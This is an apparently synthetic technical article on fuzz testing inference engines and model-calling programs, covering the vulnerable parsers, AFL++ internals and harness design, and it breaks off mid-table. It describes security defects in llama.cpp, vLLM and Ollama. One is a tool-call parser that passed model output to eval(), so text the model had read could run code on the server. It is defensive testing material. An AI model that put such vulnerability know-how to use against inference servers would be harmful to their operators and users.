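# Fuzz testing of software that runs or calls machine-learning models

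## Where software built around a model can fail

In fuzz testing, or fuzzing, a program generates many inputs, runs the code under test on each one and checks for crashes, hangs and other failures. Many of the inputs are slightly broken versions of valid ones, such as a JSON document with a bracket missing, a file whose header gives a length larger than the file itself, or a negative number where the programmer expected a positive one. AFL++, a widely used open-source fuzzer, does coverage-guided fuzzing, which means it records which parts of the program each input executes and keeps the inputs that reach new code to mutate them further.

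A handwritten test checks a case that its author thought of, and that author often wrote the code too. *Beyond Microservices* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in services that run language models, cites an analysis of Hugging Face's Transformers library and the model server vLLM in which most bugs had escaped the existing tests, often because the test cases were inadequate. A fuzzer would not necessarily have caught them. The largest group, about 40%, came from misuse of programming interfaces, and a strange input exposes such a mistake only if it leads the program to the faulty call.

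In writing about AI, "fuzzing" refers to three activities. Fuzz testing in the original sense tests ordinary code, which here means the parsers, loaders and schedulers around a model. Prompt fuzzing mutates prompts to find wording that makes a model misbehave, and llama.cpp's *Security Policy* uses the word this way when it recommends "fuzzing for prompt injection". Library fuzzing generates small programs that call deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch to find operations that crash or return wrong numbers.

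The ordinary code around a model deserves the most attention in testing. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 closed bug reports from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three command-line tools that pass a programmer's requests to a model. They traced 21.4% of the bugs to faulty connections with other services, 15.9% to configuration and setup, and only 10.0% to the model's own behaviour. The last figure is low partly because the researchers did not generally count an isolated wrong answer as a bug, and users seldom reported one.

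### One request, part by part

A hypothetical command-line program summarises a text file. The user types a command with the file's name and a few options, and the program sends the text to a model server on the same machine. The server runs the model and returns a summary. It contains an inference engine, such as llama.cpp, vLLM or SGLang, which is the software that loads a model's weights and runs it.

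The program first reads its command-line options and its configuration, which may be in environment variables or settings files. The user controls all of these, but anyone whose project the user has copied controls them in part, since many tools read settings from the current directory. Zhang and colleagues attributed 127 bugs to environment variables, 63 to command parsing and 45 to badly formatted arguments. These are a small share of the total, but a fuzzer can reach this code without a model or a network.

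The server has loaded a model file, which consists of metadata followed by the weights, a very large set of numbers. The model's publisher controls every byte of the file. In GGUF, the binary format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, the metadata includes the shapes, counts and types of the blocks of weights. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, point out that the loader uses those fields to decide how much memory to allocate and how far to read, so it must compare them with the actual length of the file. Arithmetic on the fields can also cause an integer overflow, in which a result exceeds the largest number that its type can hold and wraps round to a small one. A buffer of that size is too short, and the code reads or writes past its end. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an integer overflow, now fixed,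 in llama.cpp's GGUF parser.

The summariser's request arrives at the server over HTTP, usually as a JSON document that holds the messages and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. Any client that can reach the server controls this text, and Tokarev and Itach note that llama.cpp's bundled server runs without authentication by default. A request can be valid JSON and still do harm. Averlon's *CVE-2026-21869* records that llama.cpp's server accepted a negative value for a field called `n_discard`, which led to writes outside the intended memory when the model's context filled up. The record listed no fix when it was published. The server could prevent this by rejecting negative values when it parses the request. Some other parsing failures don't cause a crash. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a llama.cpp report in which a malformed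 `system_prompt` setting made the system hang without a warning.

A model reads a conversation as one string, which a chat template builds from a list of messages. The template is a small program, usually written in Jinja. In the simplest example in Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, it loops over the messages, writes each one's role and content, adds a marker that ends the message, and then opens the assistant's turn. The template engine therefore takes input from both the publisher, who ships the template with the model, and the client, who writes the messages. Because a template is a program, an engine that runs it without restrictions lets the publisher run code on the user's machine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) describes such a defect in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp that took the template from the model file's metadata. The remedy is to render templates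 in a sandbox that blocks access to the rest of the program. A less serious failure occurs because Jinja has several implementations. Hugging Face warns that a template that calls Python's string methods works in Python but breaks elsewhere.

The tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with an integer. The client controls the text, and the publisher controls the vocabulary the tokenizer uses. In llama.cpp, the tokenizer once mixed signed and unsigned integers when comparing sizes before copying tokens, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025). The same bits can represent a negative signed integer or a huge unsigned one, so the size check could wrongly pass, and crafted text could make the code write past the end of a buffer. Version b5721 contains the patch.

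Suppose the summariser needs its answer as JSON. It can attach a grammar, a formal description of the permitted output. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines grammar-constrained decoding as restricting the candidate tokens at each step so that the output stays compatible with a formal language. The engine works out which tokens could legally follow the text so far and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, gives the example of a grammar that allows only the answers "Positive" and "Negative". If each token were one letter, the engine would permit only "P" or "N" at the start, and only "o" after "P".

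Clients can often supply the grammar themselves. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that its predecessor handled grammars supplied at runtime poorly because it had to compile every grammar in advance. Compiling an untrusted grammar also carries the usual risks of parsing. Crucible's *Known CVEs*, a list of llama.cpp defects, includes a stack buffer overflow in the grammar handler, and Liu and colleagues cite a vLLM server that crashed on requests with output-format settings. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits the guarantee provided by a grammar to completed strings, and does not guarantee that generation will terminate or that the output's meaning will be correct. The summariser therefore still has to handle answers that hit their length limit halfway through a JSON object.

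Once the prompt has been converted to tokens, the scheduler decides which waiting requests run in the next step. It also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the engine doesn't have to recompute them. According to Gordic, vLLM's cache consists of blocks that hold 16 tokens each by default, so a prompt of 17 new tokens needs two blocks. Prompt lengths on either side of a block boundary are natural test values. Because the scheduler's input depends on the length and timing of all clients' requests, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mutate timed sequences of requests instead of single ones in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*.

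The forward pass uses the client's tokens and the publisher's weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. The engine picks one, appends it and repeats the process. This computation is slow, and random sampling can give a different answer each time, so it is poorly suited to a fuzzer, which needs thousands of quick, repeatable executions. Testers usually replace the model with a stub that quickly returns prepared answers, but the tests then miss some real defects. Liu and colleagues attributed 53 cases to data whose dimensions did not fit the numerical operation that received it, and a stub never performs that operation.

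Finally, some code has to parse the model's answer, for example to extract JSON or a tool call, which is the model's structured request to run a function with certain arguments. Anyone whose text the model has read may have influenced that answer, including the author of a file the user wanted to summarise. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) describes a vulnerability in vLLM's tool-call parser for the Qwen3-Coder model. When the parser did not recognise an argument's type, it could pass the argument to `eval()`, a Python function that executes text as code. Any authenticated user who could get the model to repeat a piece of code could run it on the server. Version 0.10.1.1 contains the fix.

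### What the programming language changes

The same kind of bad input can have quite different effects in different parts of the program, depending largely on the language each part is written in. The table shows the usual pattern.

| Part | Who can control its input | Usual language |
|---|---|---|
| Options and configuration | User; author of a copied project | Python, Go, Rust or TypeScript |
| Model-file loader | Model publisher | C++ in llama.cpp; Python with Rust libraries in vLLM |
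| HTTP request parser | Network client | Python in vLLM; C++ in llama.cpp; Go in Ollama |
| Chat template | Publisher (template); client (messages) | Python; C++ in llama.cpp |
| Tokenizer | Client (text); publisher (vocabulary) | C++ or Rust |
| Grammar | Network client or application developer | C++ or Rust |
| Scheduler | All clients together | Python in vLLM; C++ in llama.cpp |
| Forward pass | Client (tokens); publisher (weights) | C++ and GPU code |
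| Answer parser | The model, and whoever wrote the text it read | Python; C++ in llama.cpp |

Suppose a program reserves space for 16 numbers and a bad input makes it write to position 20. Python raises an error, and Go stops the current operation with a panic. Ordinary C and C++ arrays have no such check, so the program overwrites whatever is stored where position 20 would be. NSA's *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023) lists this buffer overflow as a memory-safety error, along with use after free, in which code keeps using memory that the program has already released. Tokarev and Itach found use-after-free errors in llama.cpp, where programmers allocate and free memory by hand. The Debian package of llama.cpp contains about 354,000 lines of C++, 51,000 of C and 30,000 of Python.

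A program that corrupts its memory may keep running with damaged data and fail much later in unrelated code, or never visibly fail. Testers therefore compile C and C++ targets with a sanitizer, a compiler feature that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory.

Programs written in more than one language need particular care where one language passes data to another. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, in *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, fuzzed the model files that Ollama reads. Ollama's Go code accepted oversized metadata fields, and the C++ engine behind it copied one of them into a fixed-size structure without checking the length again. As a result, the program was not memory-safe even though its Go code was. A large rewrite later removed the defect, but a length check before the copy would also have fixed it.

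Python and Go code still fails. The `eval()` defect above was pure Python. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz also describe Go code in Ollama that read a registry's response into memory with no upper limit, so a hostile registry could exhaust the machine's memory. The oracle, the rule that decides whether a run failed, therefore has to cover more than crashes. In the 929 bugs that Liu and colleagues studied, crashes made up 65% of symptoms, including failed installations. Among the 664 symptoms that appeared while an engine was starting up or serving a model, 363 (about 55%) were crashes. The rest included wrong output, slow responses and hangs.

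### The order of work

A tester first chooses an entry point, a function that accepts untrusted input and runs quickly without a real model. *Specialized Harnesses*, the documentation of the fuzzing toolkit Crucible, lists separate entry points in llama.cpp for the GGUF parser, the tokenizer, the grammar, the template engine and the tool-call parser. It also lists one that calls the server's request-parsing functions directly, without running an HTTP server. A Fuzz Introspector (2025) coverage report shows that Google's public fuzzing of llama.cpp already includes the chat template and the grammar, so a newcomer may find more bugs in parts that are fuzzed less.

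The number of bugs users report in a part is a weak guide to whether to fuzz it. Liu and colleagues traced only 41 cases, about 4%, to the handling of input and output. But their data came from issue trackers, and most people who file issues send well-formed requests, so the figure is little evidence of what malformed ones would do.

The tester next writes the harness, a small program that passes each generated input to the chosen function. The tester then collects seeds, a set of small valid inputs for the fuzzer to mutate, and starts the run, which may last hours or days. A single defect can produce hundreds of failing inputs, so the tester groups the failures by cause, reproduces each one and decides whether it is a defect in the program, a fault in the harness or behaviour that the developers intended. Finally, the tester decides when to stop. If a run has found no new code for a long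 time, it may have reached all the code it can, or it may be stuck at a check that none of its inputs can pass. The tester has to read the coverage to tell which.

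## How AFL++ searches for new behaviour

AFL++ grew out of AFL (american fuzzy lop), Michał Zalewski's fuzzer, which made coverage-guided fuzzing common practice. Work on AFL had almost stopped by 2019. Its changelog lists no release between November 2017 and July 2019, and the July release changed only comments and licence headers. Meanwhile, researchers published their improvements as separate modified copies of AFL, which users could not easily combine. Marc Heuse, Heiko Eißfeldt, Andrea Fioraldi and Dominik Maier, listed as maintainers in an early AFL++ README, merged many of these copies into one program. They described it in a 2020 paper, *AFL++: Combining Incremental Steps of Fuzzing Research*. AFL++ has changed a good deal since, and older descriptions are often wrong about its defaults.

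### One cycle of the loop

Before a run, the tester compiles the target with AFL++'s compiler, which inserts the instrumentation, and gives AFL++ a directory of seeds. AFL++ executes every seed, records which edges it reached and puts the seeds in a queue. Then it repeats this loop:

```
queue = seeds
seen  = coverage of all seeds

repeat until the tester stops the run:
    parent = choose an input from queue
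    n      = number of mutants the power schedule gives parent

    repeat n times:
        mutant = mutate(parent)
        outcome, coverage = run(target, mutant)

        if outcome is a crash or a hang:
            save mutant if its coverage is new among saved failures
        else if coverage contains anything not in seen:
            add coverage to seen
            add mutant to queue
```

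AFL++ picks the parent at random, with higher odds for favoured inputs. For each edge, it favours one short, fast input that reaches that edge. According to AFL++'s *Changelog*, version 4.21c introduced a new selection rule, which the developers derived from two core-years of queue data and found counterintuitive. Before using the parent, AFL++ trims it by deleting pieces and keeping the shorter version if the coverage stays the same.

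The power schedule sets how many mutants the parent gets. The formula AFL++ inherited from AFL gives an input more mutants if it runs quickly, reaches many edges or is many generations away from the seeds. An input that runs more than four times as fast as the average gets three times the usual number. The `explore` schedule uses roughly this formula. The `fast` schedule also counts how often earlier mutants followed the same path as the parent, and gives the parent fewer mutants if that path is common. In a file loader, a large share of mutants end at the same "invalid header" error, so `fast` generates fewer mutants from inputs that end there. AFL++'s main guide still lists `fast` as the default, but version 4.10c switched to `explore` after a fix to the `fast` family left `explore` slightly ahead. The guide also recommends giving each parallel instance a different schedule, which is sensible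 because the difference is so small.

Most mutations are simple edits to bytes. Suppose an input contains a length field with the value 16, stored as the four bytes `10 00 00 00`. The table shows what some common edits do to it.

| Edit | Example | Length the program then reads |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a bit | Change the top bit from 0 to 1 | 2,147,483,664, or −2,147,483,632 as a signed number |
| Add or subtract a small number | Subtract 17 | 4,294,967,295, or −1 as a signed number |
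| Write a boundary value | Insert the largest signed 32-bit number | 2,147,483,647 |
| Copy a block | Copy the letters "GGUF" from the start of the file | 1,179,993,927 |
| Delete a block | Remove the four bytes | Whatever the next four bytes contain |

AFL++ applies such edits in two stages. In the deterministic stage, which has been on by default since version 4.20c, it works through positions in the input in order. In the havoc stage, it picks several edits and positions at random and applies them all to one mutant. AFL++ records this history in the name of each saved file. Trail of Bits' *AFL++*, part of the security company's testing handbook, shows a crash file whose name includes `sig:06,src:000002,time:286,execs:13105,op:havoc,rep:4`. This means the target died with signal 6 (an abort), 286 milliseconds into the run and after 13,105 executions, on a mutant that havoc made by applying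 four edits to queue entry 2.

Since version 4.08c, AFL++ has started with a mix of edits that tends to find new paths. If it finds no new path for ten minutes, it switches to a mix that tends to cause crashes.

Splicing joins the beginning of one queue entry to the end of another. It was a standard stage in AFL, and many tutorials still describe it as one. AFL++'s developers turned it off by default in version 4.31c because research had found it counterproductive. AFL++ now splices only after going through the queue twice without finding anything new.

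AFL++ then runs the mutant and either discards it or adds it to the queue. Keeping partial successes can greatly reduce the time needed to find a defect. Suppose a defect appears only when two bytes of a 64-byte input change. One must become 8, which makes a parser treat a field as text, and the other must become 255, which makes the text too long. A random edit to one byte has a 1 in 16,384 chance (64 positions times 256 values) of making a particular one of these changes. Without feedback, both edits must occur in the same mutant, which takes about 134 million attempts with two edits each, or more than nine hours at 4,000 runs a second. With feedback, AFL++ keeps the mutant with the first edit because it reaches the text-handling code, so the two probabilities no longer multiply and the second edit needs only about another 16,384 attempts. Finding both edits would take about eight seconds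 if AFL++ mutated only these two inputs. The actual gain is smaller because AFL++ divides its time among thousands of entries in a real queue.

### The coverage map

The loop needs a cheap way to record coverage, since the instrumentation runs at every jump in the program. AFL's solution was an array of 65,536 one-byte counters. The compiler gave each basic block (a stretch of code with no jumps into or out of its middle) a random number, and inserted two operations at the start of the block:

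```
map[cur XOR prev] = map[cur XOR prev] + 1
prev = cur >> 1
```

Here `cur` is the number of the current block, and `prev` is the number of the previous block shifted right by one bit. XOR combines them bit by bit into the position of the counter for that edge. The shift distinguishes a jump from its reverse. Without it, jumps from block 12 to block 5 and from block 5 to block 12 would both use slot 9. With it, the first uses slot 3 (5 XOR 6) and the second uses slot 14 (12 XOR 2). The shift also separates tight loops, because without it every block that jumps to itself would use slot 0.

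AFL++ groups the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If a loop ran four times for the parent and runs five times for the mutant, AFL++ does not treat this as new behaviour. If it runs eight times, AFL++ keeps the mutant. Without the buckets, every input with one more list item would enter the queue. A one-byte counter would normally return to 0 after 256 executions, making the edge look as if the program never reached it, so AFL++ skips the value 0 when a counter wraps.

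A more serious problem with the classic scheme is that block numbers are random, so two edges can share a slot. If the program has already executed one of them, AFL++ may discard an input that reaches the other for the first time because it doesn't detect the new edge.

The expected loss follows from a standard argument. With *m* slots and *n* edges, each edge misses a given slot with probability 1 − 1/*m*, so the slot stays empty with probability (1 − 1/*m*)^*n*, or approximately e^(−*n*/*m*). The expected number of occupied slots is therefore *m*(1 − e^(−*n*/*m*)). Compared with the *n* slots that the edges would occupy if none collided, the share lost is

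1 − (*m*/*n*)(1 − e^(−*n*/*m*)).

With 10,000 edges in 65,536 slots, the loss is about 7%, because the edges occupy only about 9,270 slots. About 14% of edges share a slot, since each collision involves at least two edges. At 50,000 edges, the loss rises to about 30%. A parser alone may have a few thousand edges, but a program that includes an inference engine can have far more.

Current AFL++ avoids these collisions by numbering the edges instead of hashing them, so each instrumented edge gets its own slot in a map as large as the program requires. AFL++'s feature notes describe the coverage as "non-colliding" in both of its main compilers, `afl-clang-fast` and `afl-clang-lto`. In one example from AFL++'s guide, 7,849 inputs reached 4,331 of the target's 9,960 edges. PCGUARD, the method `afl-clang-fast` uses, became the default in mid-2020, according to openSUSE's package log from July of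 that year. The classic rule is still available as an option.

Unique slots do not help with an edge that the compiler never instrumented. Optimising compilers often replace a branch with a single instruction that selects one of two values, which leaves no jump to count. AFL++ added support for such selections in 4.00c. According to the release notes in openSUSE's package log, version 4.33c (2025) began to instrument "hidden edges", which had made up about 5% of the total. Version 4.35c extended this to both main compilers. A coverage percentage from an older version may therefore have a different denominator from one measured today.

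Edge coverage has a limit that better numbering can't remove. If a program copies `len` bytes into a 16-byte buffer without a check, lengths of 16 and 17 can execute the same edges. The map then can't guide AFL++ from 16 to 17, and AFL++ reaches 17 only because boundary edits are common. AFL++ offers finer measures that include the previous edges or the calling function, but its developers say these are usually less effective.

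### Checks that random edits rarely pass

Comparisons with a specific value cause a similar difficulty. A loader might read the first four bytes of a file as one 32-bit number and reject the file unless they spell "GGUF". A seed that starts with "AAAA" and a mutant that starts with "GGUA" take the same error path, so the mutant's three correct letters produce no new coverage.

A random guess at the four-byte value has a 1 in 2^32 chance of being right, or about 1 in 4.29 billion. At 4,000 runs a second, finding the value takes 12.4 days on average, with a 37% chance of taking longer. Even this estimate assumes that every mutant changes those four bytes and nothing else.

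Comparison logging, or CmpLog, removes most of the guessing. AFL++ took the idea from a research fuzzer named Redqueen. The tester compiles a second copy of the target with the setting `AFL_LLVM_CMPLOG=1` and passes it to AFL++ with the `-c` option. This copy records the two values in each comparison. AFL++ then proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces as many bytes of the input as it can with random ones, as long as the program still follows the same path. The first four bytes might become `B2 73 1E 9C`. Random bytes are easy to locate later, whereas a value of zero could have come from anywhere in a file full of zeros.
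2. It runs the second copy, which logs that the program compared `9C1E73B2` with `46554747`. These are the four input bytes and the marker, each as a number with its lowest byte first in memory.
3. It searches the input for the first value, trying both byte orders, and finds it at position 0.
4. It writes the other value there, so that the file starts with "GGUF", and runs the target again. The program passes the check and reaches a new edge, and AFL++ keeps the input.

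This takes a small number of runs instead of billions. A valid GGUF file already contains the marker, so good seeds already pass this check. But loaders later make many similar comparisons, for instance against version numbers, type codes and metadata field names, and no seed corpus covers them all.

The method works when the program compares unmodified input bytes. If the loader first multiplies the value or decodes it from base64, the logged value no longer appears in the input. AFL++ can solve some simple transformations, including arithmetic and, since version 4.08c, base64, but not a cryptographic hash. For checksums, AFL++'s developers recommend removing the check from the fuzzing build. All AFL++ compilers define the macro `FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION`, which lets the programmer skip a check in that build without changing the released program.

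An alternative to CmpLog, laf-intel, has the compiler split a four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons, each with its own edge. AFL++ keeps every input that gets one more byte right, so it then needs about 256 guesses for each byte, or 1,024 in total. The AFL++ developers consider CmpLog the better method in most cases, and Trail of Bits rate it above the equivalent in any other fuzzer, but neither gives measurements. Using one CmpLog build for everything slows fuzzing by about 15%, so testers usually run CmpLog on only one or two processor cores.

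A simpler remedy is a dictionary, a text file of strings that AFL++ inserts into inputs or writes over parts of them. A dictionary for a GGUF loader might contain `"GGUF"` and `"general.architecture"`, and one for a chat-template engine `"{%"`, `"endfor"` and `"messages"`. There are about 3,000 ways to write one of 50 four-byte entries over a 64-byte input, and AFL++ could try them all in under a second. Dictionaries help most where CmpLog has no comparison to log, as in parsers that look up each character in a table. The tester can write a dictionary by hand or have the compiler generate it from the constants in the program's comparisons, which `afl-clang-lto` does automatically and `afl-clang-fast` does on request.

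Some formats need changes that neither method provides. If a file stores the length of a section, inserting a byte into that section makes the length wrong, and the parser may reject nearly every mutant. A custom mutator, a small library that the tester writes and AFL++ loads, can correct the length after each edit or do the mutation itself. AFL++ comes with several that build inputs from a grammar, so that a mutated JSON document or template is still mostly well formed. A mutator that produces only valid documents never tests the error handling, so testers can run it on some cores and ordinary byte edits on others.

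### Running the target quickly

All of these methods depend on running tests quickly. Starting a program means loading it into memory, linking its libraries and running its initialisation code, which can take longer than the test itself. AFL++ therefore starts the program once and pauses it just before its `main` function. For each input, this paused process, called the fork server, copies itself with the operating system's `fork` call, and the copy runs the test and exits. Forking is fast because the copies share memory until one of them writes to it, and each test starts from the same state. If a program has to load something large first, such as a tokenizer's vocabulary, the tester can delay the pause until after loading.

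Persistent mode is faster still, because one process handles thousands of inputs in a loop. The tester writes a harness that calls the code under test directly:

```cpp
extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Header h = {};
    parse_header(data, size, &h);   // the code under test
    free_header(&h);                // leave nothing for the next run
    return 0;
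}
```

AFL++'s developers say persistent mode makes fuzzing 2 to 20 times faster, and Trail of Bits says it is 10 to 20 times faster than the fork server. The gain is largest for small, fast functions, where creating a process takes up most of each run. Trail of Bits treats a speed below 1,000 runs a second as a sign that the tester isn't using persistent mode.

Running many inputs in one process means that one test can affect the next. If the harness leaves a global variable changed, an input may crash only because of the inputs before it, and the saved file won't reproduce the crash on its own. If the harness doesn't free memory, the process grows until it fails. And if the code calls `exit()` on bad input, as many command-line programs do, the process ends and AFL++ has to start another.

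AFL++ measures this kind of interference with a figure called stability. When it keeps a new input, it runs the input several times (seven by default) and checks whether the counters match. Stability is the share of edges whose counters never varied. If 200 of 4,000 edges varied, stability is 95%. AFL++ treats a varying edge as fully explored from then on, so that random changes don't fill the queue with false discoveries. As a result, it also misses real discoveries at that edge.

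Low stability can come from leftover state, threads, clocks and random numbers, including the random sampling that a stub model avoids. Trail of Bits advises keeping stability near 100%. Below 85%, it recommends going back to passing inputs through a file or standard input, where each test gets a new process.

Running more instances of AFL++ on additional processor cores also helps. The instances share a directory and import one another's finds. Trail of Bits describes the speed as rising linearly with the number of physical cores, but AFL++'s developers say this stops at between 32 and 64 cores on one machine, depending on the target.

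### Sanitizers and their cost

AFL++ counts a run as a crash when a signal from the operating system kills the process. It treats a program that prints an error and exits with a failure code as having finished normally. It does the same for a program that writes past the end of a buffer without crashing. Sanitizers turn these buffer errors into crashes.

AddressSanitizer (ASan) records which bytes of memory the program may use, using one byte for every eight bytes of memory. It surrounds each buffer with forbidden zones and temporarily forbids access to buffers the program has freed. The compiler inserts a check of this record before every read and write. If a program writes to position 16 of a 16-byte buffer, whose last valid position is 15, the write lands in a forbidden zone, and ASan stops the program and prints where the error occurred and where the buffer was allocated. ASan can miss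 an error that jumps over the forbidden zone into another valid buffer, or one that overruns a field inside a structure and damages only the next field.

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) checks for operations whose result the C and C++ standards leave undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for the type. By default, it does not report the same overflow in unsigned integers, because the standards specify that the result wraps round. This matters for model files, since sizes are normally unsigned. If a file declares 2^62 + 1 numbers of 4 bytes each, the total size is 2^64 + 4 bytes, which wraps to 4 in a 64-bit integer, so the loader allocates only 4 bytes. UBSan reports nothing, and ASan reports an error only once the loader writes a second number. Clang has a separate option that reports unsigned overflow, but it also reports deliberate wrapping, as in hash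 functions.

ASan typically makes a program run about half as fast, and it uses much more memory. UBSan usually has less overhead. ASan also reserves about 20 terabytes of address space (not physical memory), so AFL++'s `-m` option for limiting memory doesn't work with it. This removes an easy way to detect inputs that make a loader request far too much memory.

Because sanitizers slow execution, testers seldom use them on every core. AFL++'s developers recommend one instance for each type of sanitizer. Ordinary instances explore quickly, and the sanitized one imports the inputs they find and runs them again. Trail of Bits suggests one ASan instance for every four to eight ordinary ones, or four to six on a 32-core machine. There is a good argument for the higher number, because ordinary instances share only inputs that reach new coverage. A mutant that overruns a buffer by one byte on a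 familiar path adds no coverage, so an ordinary instance discards it and the ASan instance never receives it. Only a sanitized instance that generates such a mutant itself will find the defect. A mode named SAND, which AFL++ added in 4.31c, reduces this problem by running each mutant in the ordinary build and repeating only those with an unusual execution pattern in the sanitized one.

### The current version and related fuzzers

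AFL++ 4.35c came out in December 2025. Fedora, another Linux distribution, had 4.40c in its development packages by June 2026, according to Red Hat Bugzilla's *AFL's GCC plugin reports error* (2026). Besides the work on hidden edges, the 2025 releases improved CmpLog and, in 4.34c, added IJON, which lets a programmer mark a variable in the target, such as the number of free blocks in a cache, so that AFL++ treats new values of it as new coverage. This guides the search in code where different states execute the same edges.

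Testers who upgrade to AFL++ 4.30c or later need to recompile any targets they built for CmpLog with an earlier version. Version 4.30c also removed the old `afl-gcc` and `afl-clang` compilers, although the main guide still lists them as a last resort. Test results are easier to compare if the tester records the AFL++ version, compiler and power schedule with them.

Three other fuzzers use much the same loop. libFuzzer, part of the LLVM compiler project, links the fuzzer and the code under test into one program. It is the quickest to set up, and AFL++ and honggfuzz also accept its interface, the `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput` function above. honggfuzz, which began at Google, can also take coverage from the processor's tracing hardware. LibAFL is a Rust library for building new fuzzers, and Trail of Bits recommend it for research and unusual targets. A tester with one good harness can use several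 of these together. AFL++'s developers strongly recommend running libFuzzer and honggfuzz in parallel with AFL++, which can import the inputs they find, because each fuzzer mutates and selects inputs differently. Tools for other languages include cargo-fuzz for Rust and Atheris for Python, both built on libFuzzer. A tester fuzzing a Python command-line program would normally start with Atheris, since AFL++'s compilers instrument C and C++.

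## Testing command-line programs that call a model

Suppose the summariser described earlier also saves its summary to disk, so it acts on the model's reply as well as showing it. The tester first lists the program's inputs, then replaces the model with a stub, and then feeds generated replies to the code that reads the answer. If the tester only compiled the program with AFL++ and started the fuzzer, the program would spend nearly all of each run waiting for the model, and AFL++ would mutate only one of its inputs.

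### Delivering each input

AFL++ produces one string of bytes for each run. The table shows how those bytes can become each of the summariser's inputs.

| Input | How the bytes reach the program | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt on standard input | AFL++ sends them there by default | `afl-fuzz -i in -o out -- ./summarise` |
| Prompt file | AFL++ writes a file and puts its name in place of `@@` | `... -- ./summarise @@` |
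| Configuration file | The same, or a file at a fixed path | `... -- ./summarise --config @@ notes.txt` |
| Options and arguments | A header file rebuilds them from standard input | `AFL_INIT_SET0("summarise");` |
| Environment variables | Extra lines at the start of `main` set them | `setenv("SUMMARISE_MODEL", value, 1);` |
| Model's reply | The stub returns them | `return strdup(fuzz_input);` |

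Some tools accept only file names ending in `.txt`. The `-e` option sets the extension of the test file, according to Arch Linux's *afl-fuzz(8)*. The `-f` option sets the whole path, which helps when a program looks for a settings file in the current directory.

Arguments need more work because the operating system passes them to a program separately from its files. Zalewski (2015), in *argv-fuzz-inl.h*, provides a header that reads standard input and splits it into arguments at every zero byte. Two zero bytes in a row end the list. The command `summarise --max-words -1 notes.txt` becomes the following input, where `00` stands for a zero byte:

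```
summarise 00 --max-words 00 -1 00 notes.txt 00 00
```

An empty argument would look like the end of the list, so the header represents it as a single byte with the value 2. The tester includes the header and adds one of two macros at the start of `main`. `AFL_INIT_ARGV()` takes every argument from the input, including the program's name. `AFL_INIT_SET0("summarise")` always sets the program's name to `summarise` by overwriting the first string, so each seed needs a placeholder there or the first real option is lost.

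The header also has macros for persistent mode, which take a buffer but not its length and read until they find two zero bytes in a row. Bytes left over from a longer earlier input can therefore become extra arguments, unless the harness copies each input to a fresh buffer and ends it with two zero bytes. If the program parses options with C's `getopt`, the harness must also reset `optind`, the position counter, before each run. For programs whose source code is unavailable, AFL++'s *argv_fuzzing feature* includes a library that replaces the arguments at startup, but it does not work on statically linked programs.

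The header consumes standard input, so the prompt has to come from a fixed file while AFL++ mutates the options. For this reason, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, ran two AFL++ campaigns on ten Linux utilities, such as `grep` and `make`, and on new versions that Claude Code had written from the manuals. One campaign mutated the input data with no options set, and the other mutated the arguments while the data stayed fixed. They also ran an older kind of fuzzer, without coverage feedback, which varied random data and options together.

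AFL++ found 10 crashes and 7 hangs. The older fuzzer found 4 of the same hangs and 7 different crashes. AFL++ missed three of these crashes because they were in the file viewer `less`, which needs an interactive terminal that the AFL++ setup did not provide. Chat programs with a full-screen interface have the same problem, and the easiest way around it is to fuzz their non-interactive mode or call their functions directly.

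One of the hangs shows that an argument's content matters as well as its presence. Each additional consecutive `+` in a search pattern can double the memory `grep` needs to compile it, so a pattern with 27 can need more than 100 GB. The original and the rewritten program both hung because they used the same pattern library.

Shafique and colleagues ran everything in containers, since random input to a shell can start other programs or reboot the machine. An assistant that runs commands from a model's reply needs the same isolation, preferably with no network access. In the fuzzing build, the tester can also replace the function that carries out an action with one that only records it.

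### Finding useful combinations of options

Some code runs only when a particular option is used with a particular kind of file. A tool with 12 on/off options has 4,096 combinations, and at 4,000 runs a second AFL++ could try all of them on one file in about a second. A harness can use the first two bytes of each input to set the options and the rest as the file. Options that take values, or that work only alongside others, are much harder to test this way.

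*PILOT* (Shiraishi, Cao and Shinagawa, 2025) uses a language model to write the starting commands. It builds a call graph of the target program and picks up to ten central functions. For each function, it gives the model the possible call paths from `main` and lets the model read the source code and run commands in a sandbox. The model writes a script that creates an input file with a standard tool and runs the target on it. If the script misses the chosen function, PILOT tells the model which functions the script reached and asks again, up to a limit of two attempts. An ordinary fuzzer then mutates the resulting commands and files without using the model.

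For example, one defect in YARA, a tool that scans files for patterns, was in a function that reads only compiled rule files. The model inferred from the call paths that it had to write a rule, compile it with YARA's separate compiler and load the result. A subtraction in the function's size check wrapped round on very small buffers, so the program accessed memory outside the buffer.

The researchers tested the latest versions of 43 C programs, including FFmpeg and Vim, with AddressSanitizer switched on. They found 51 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 24 of the programs. Developers had confirmed 41 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 33 when the paper appeared. The most common types were buffer overflows (16) and uses of a null pointer (12).

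The comparison with earlier methods used older versions of 33 of the programs and ran each setup five times, for 24 hours each time. It gave PILOT's seeds to the same mutators that the other methods use, so only the seeds differed.

| Method compared | Source of its seeds | PILOT's average gain in edges | Vulnerabilities: PILOT / other |
|---|---|---|---|
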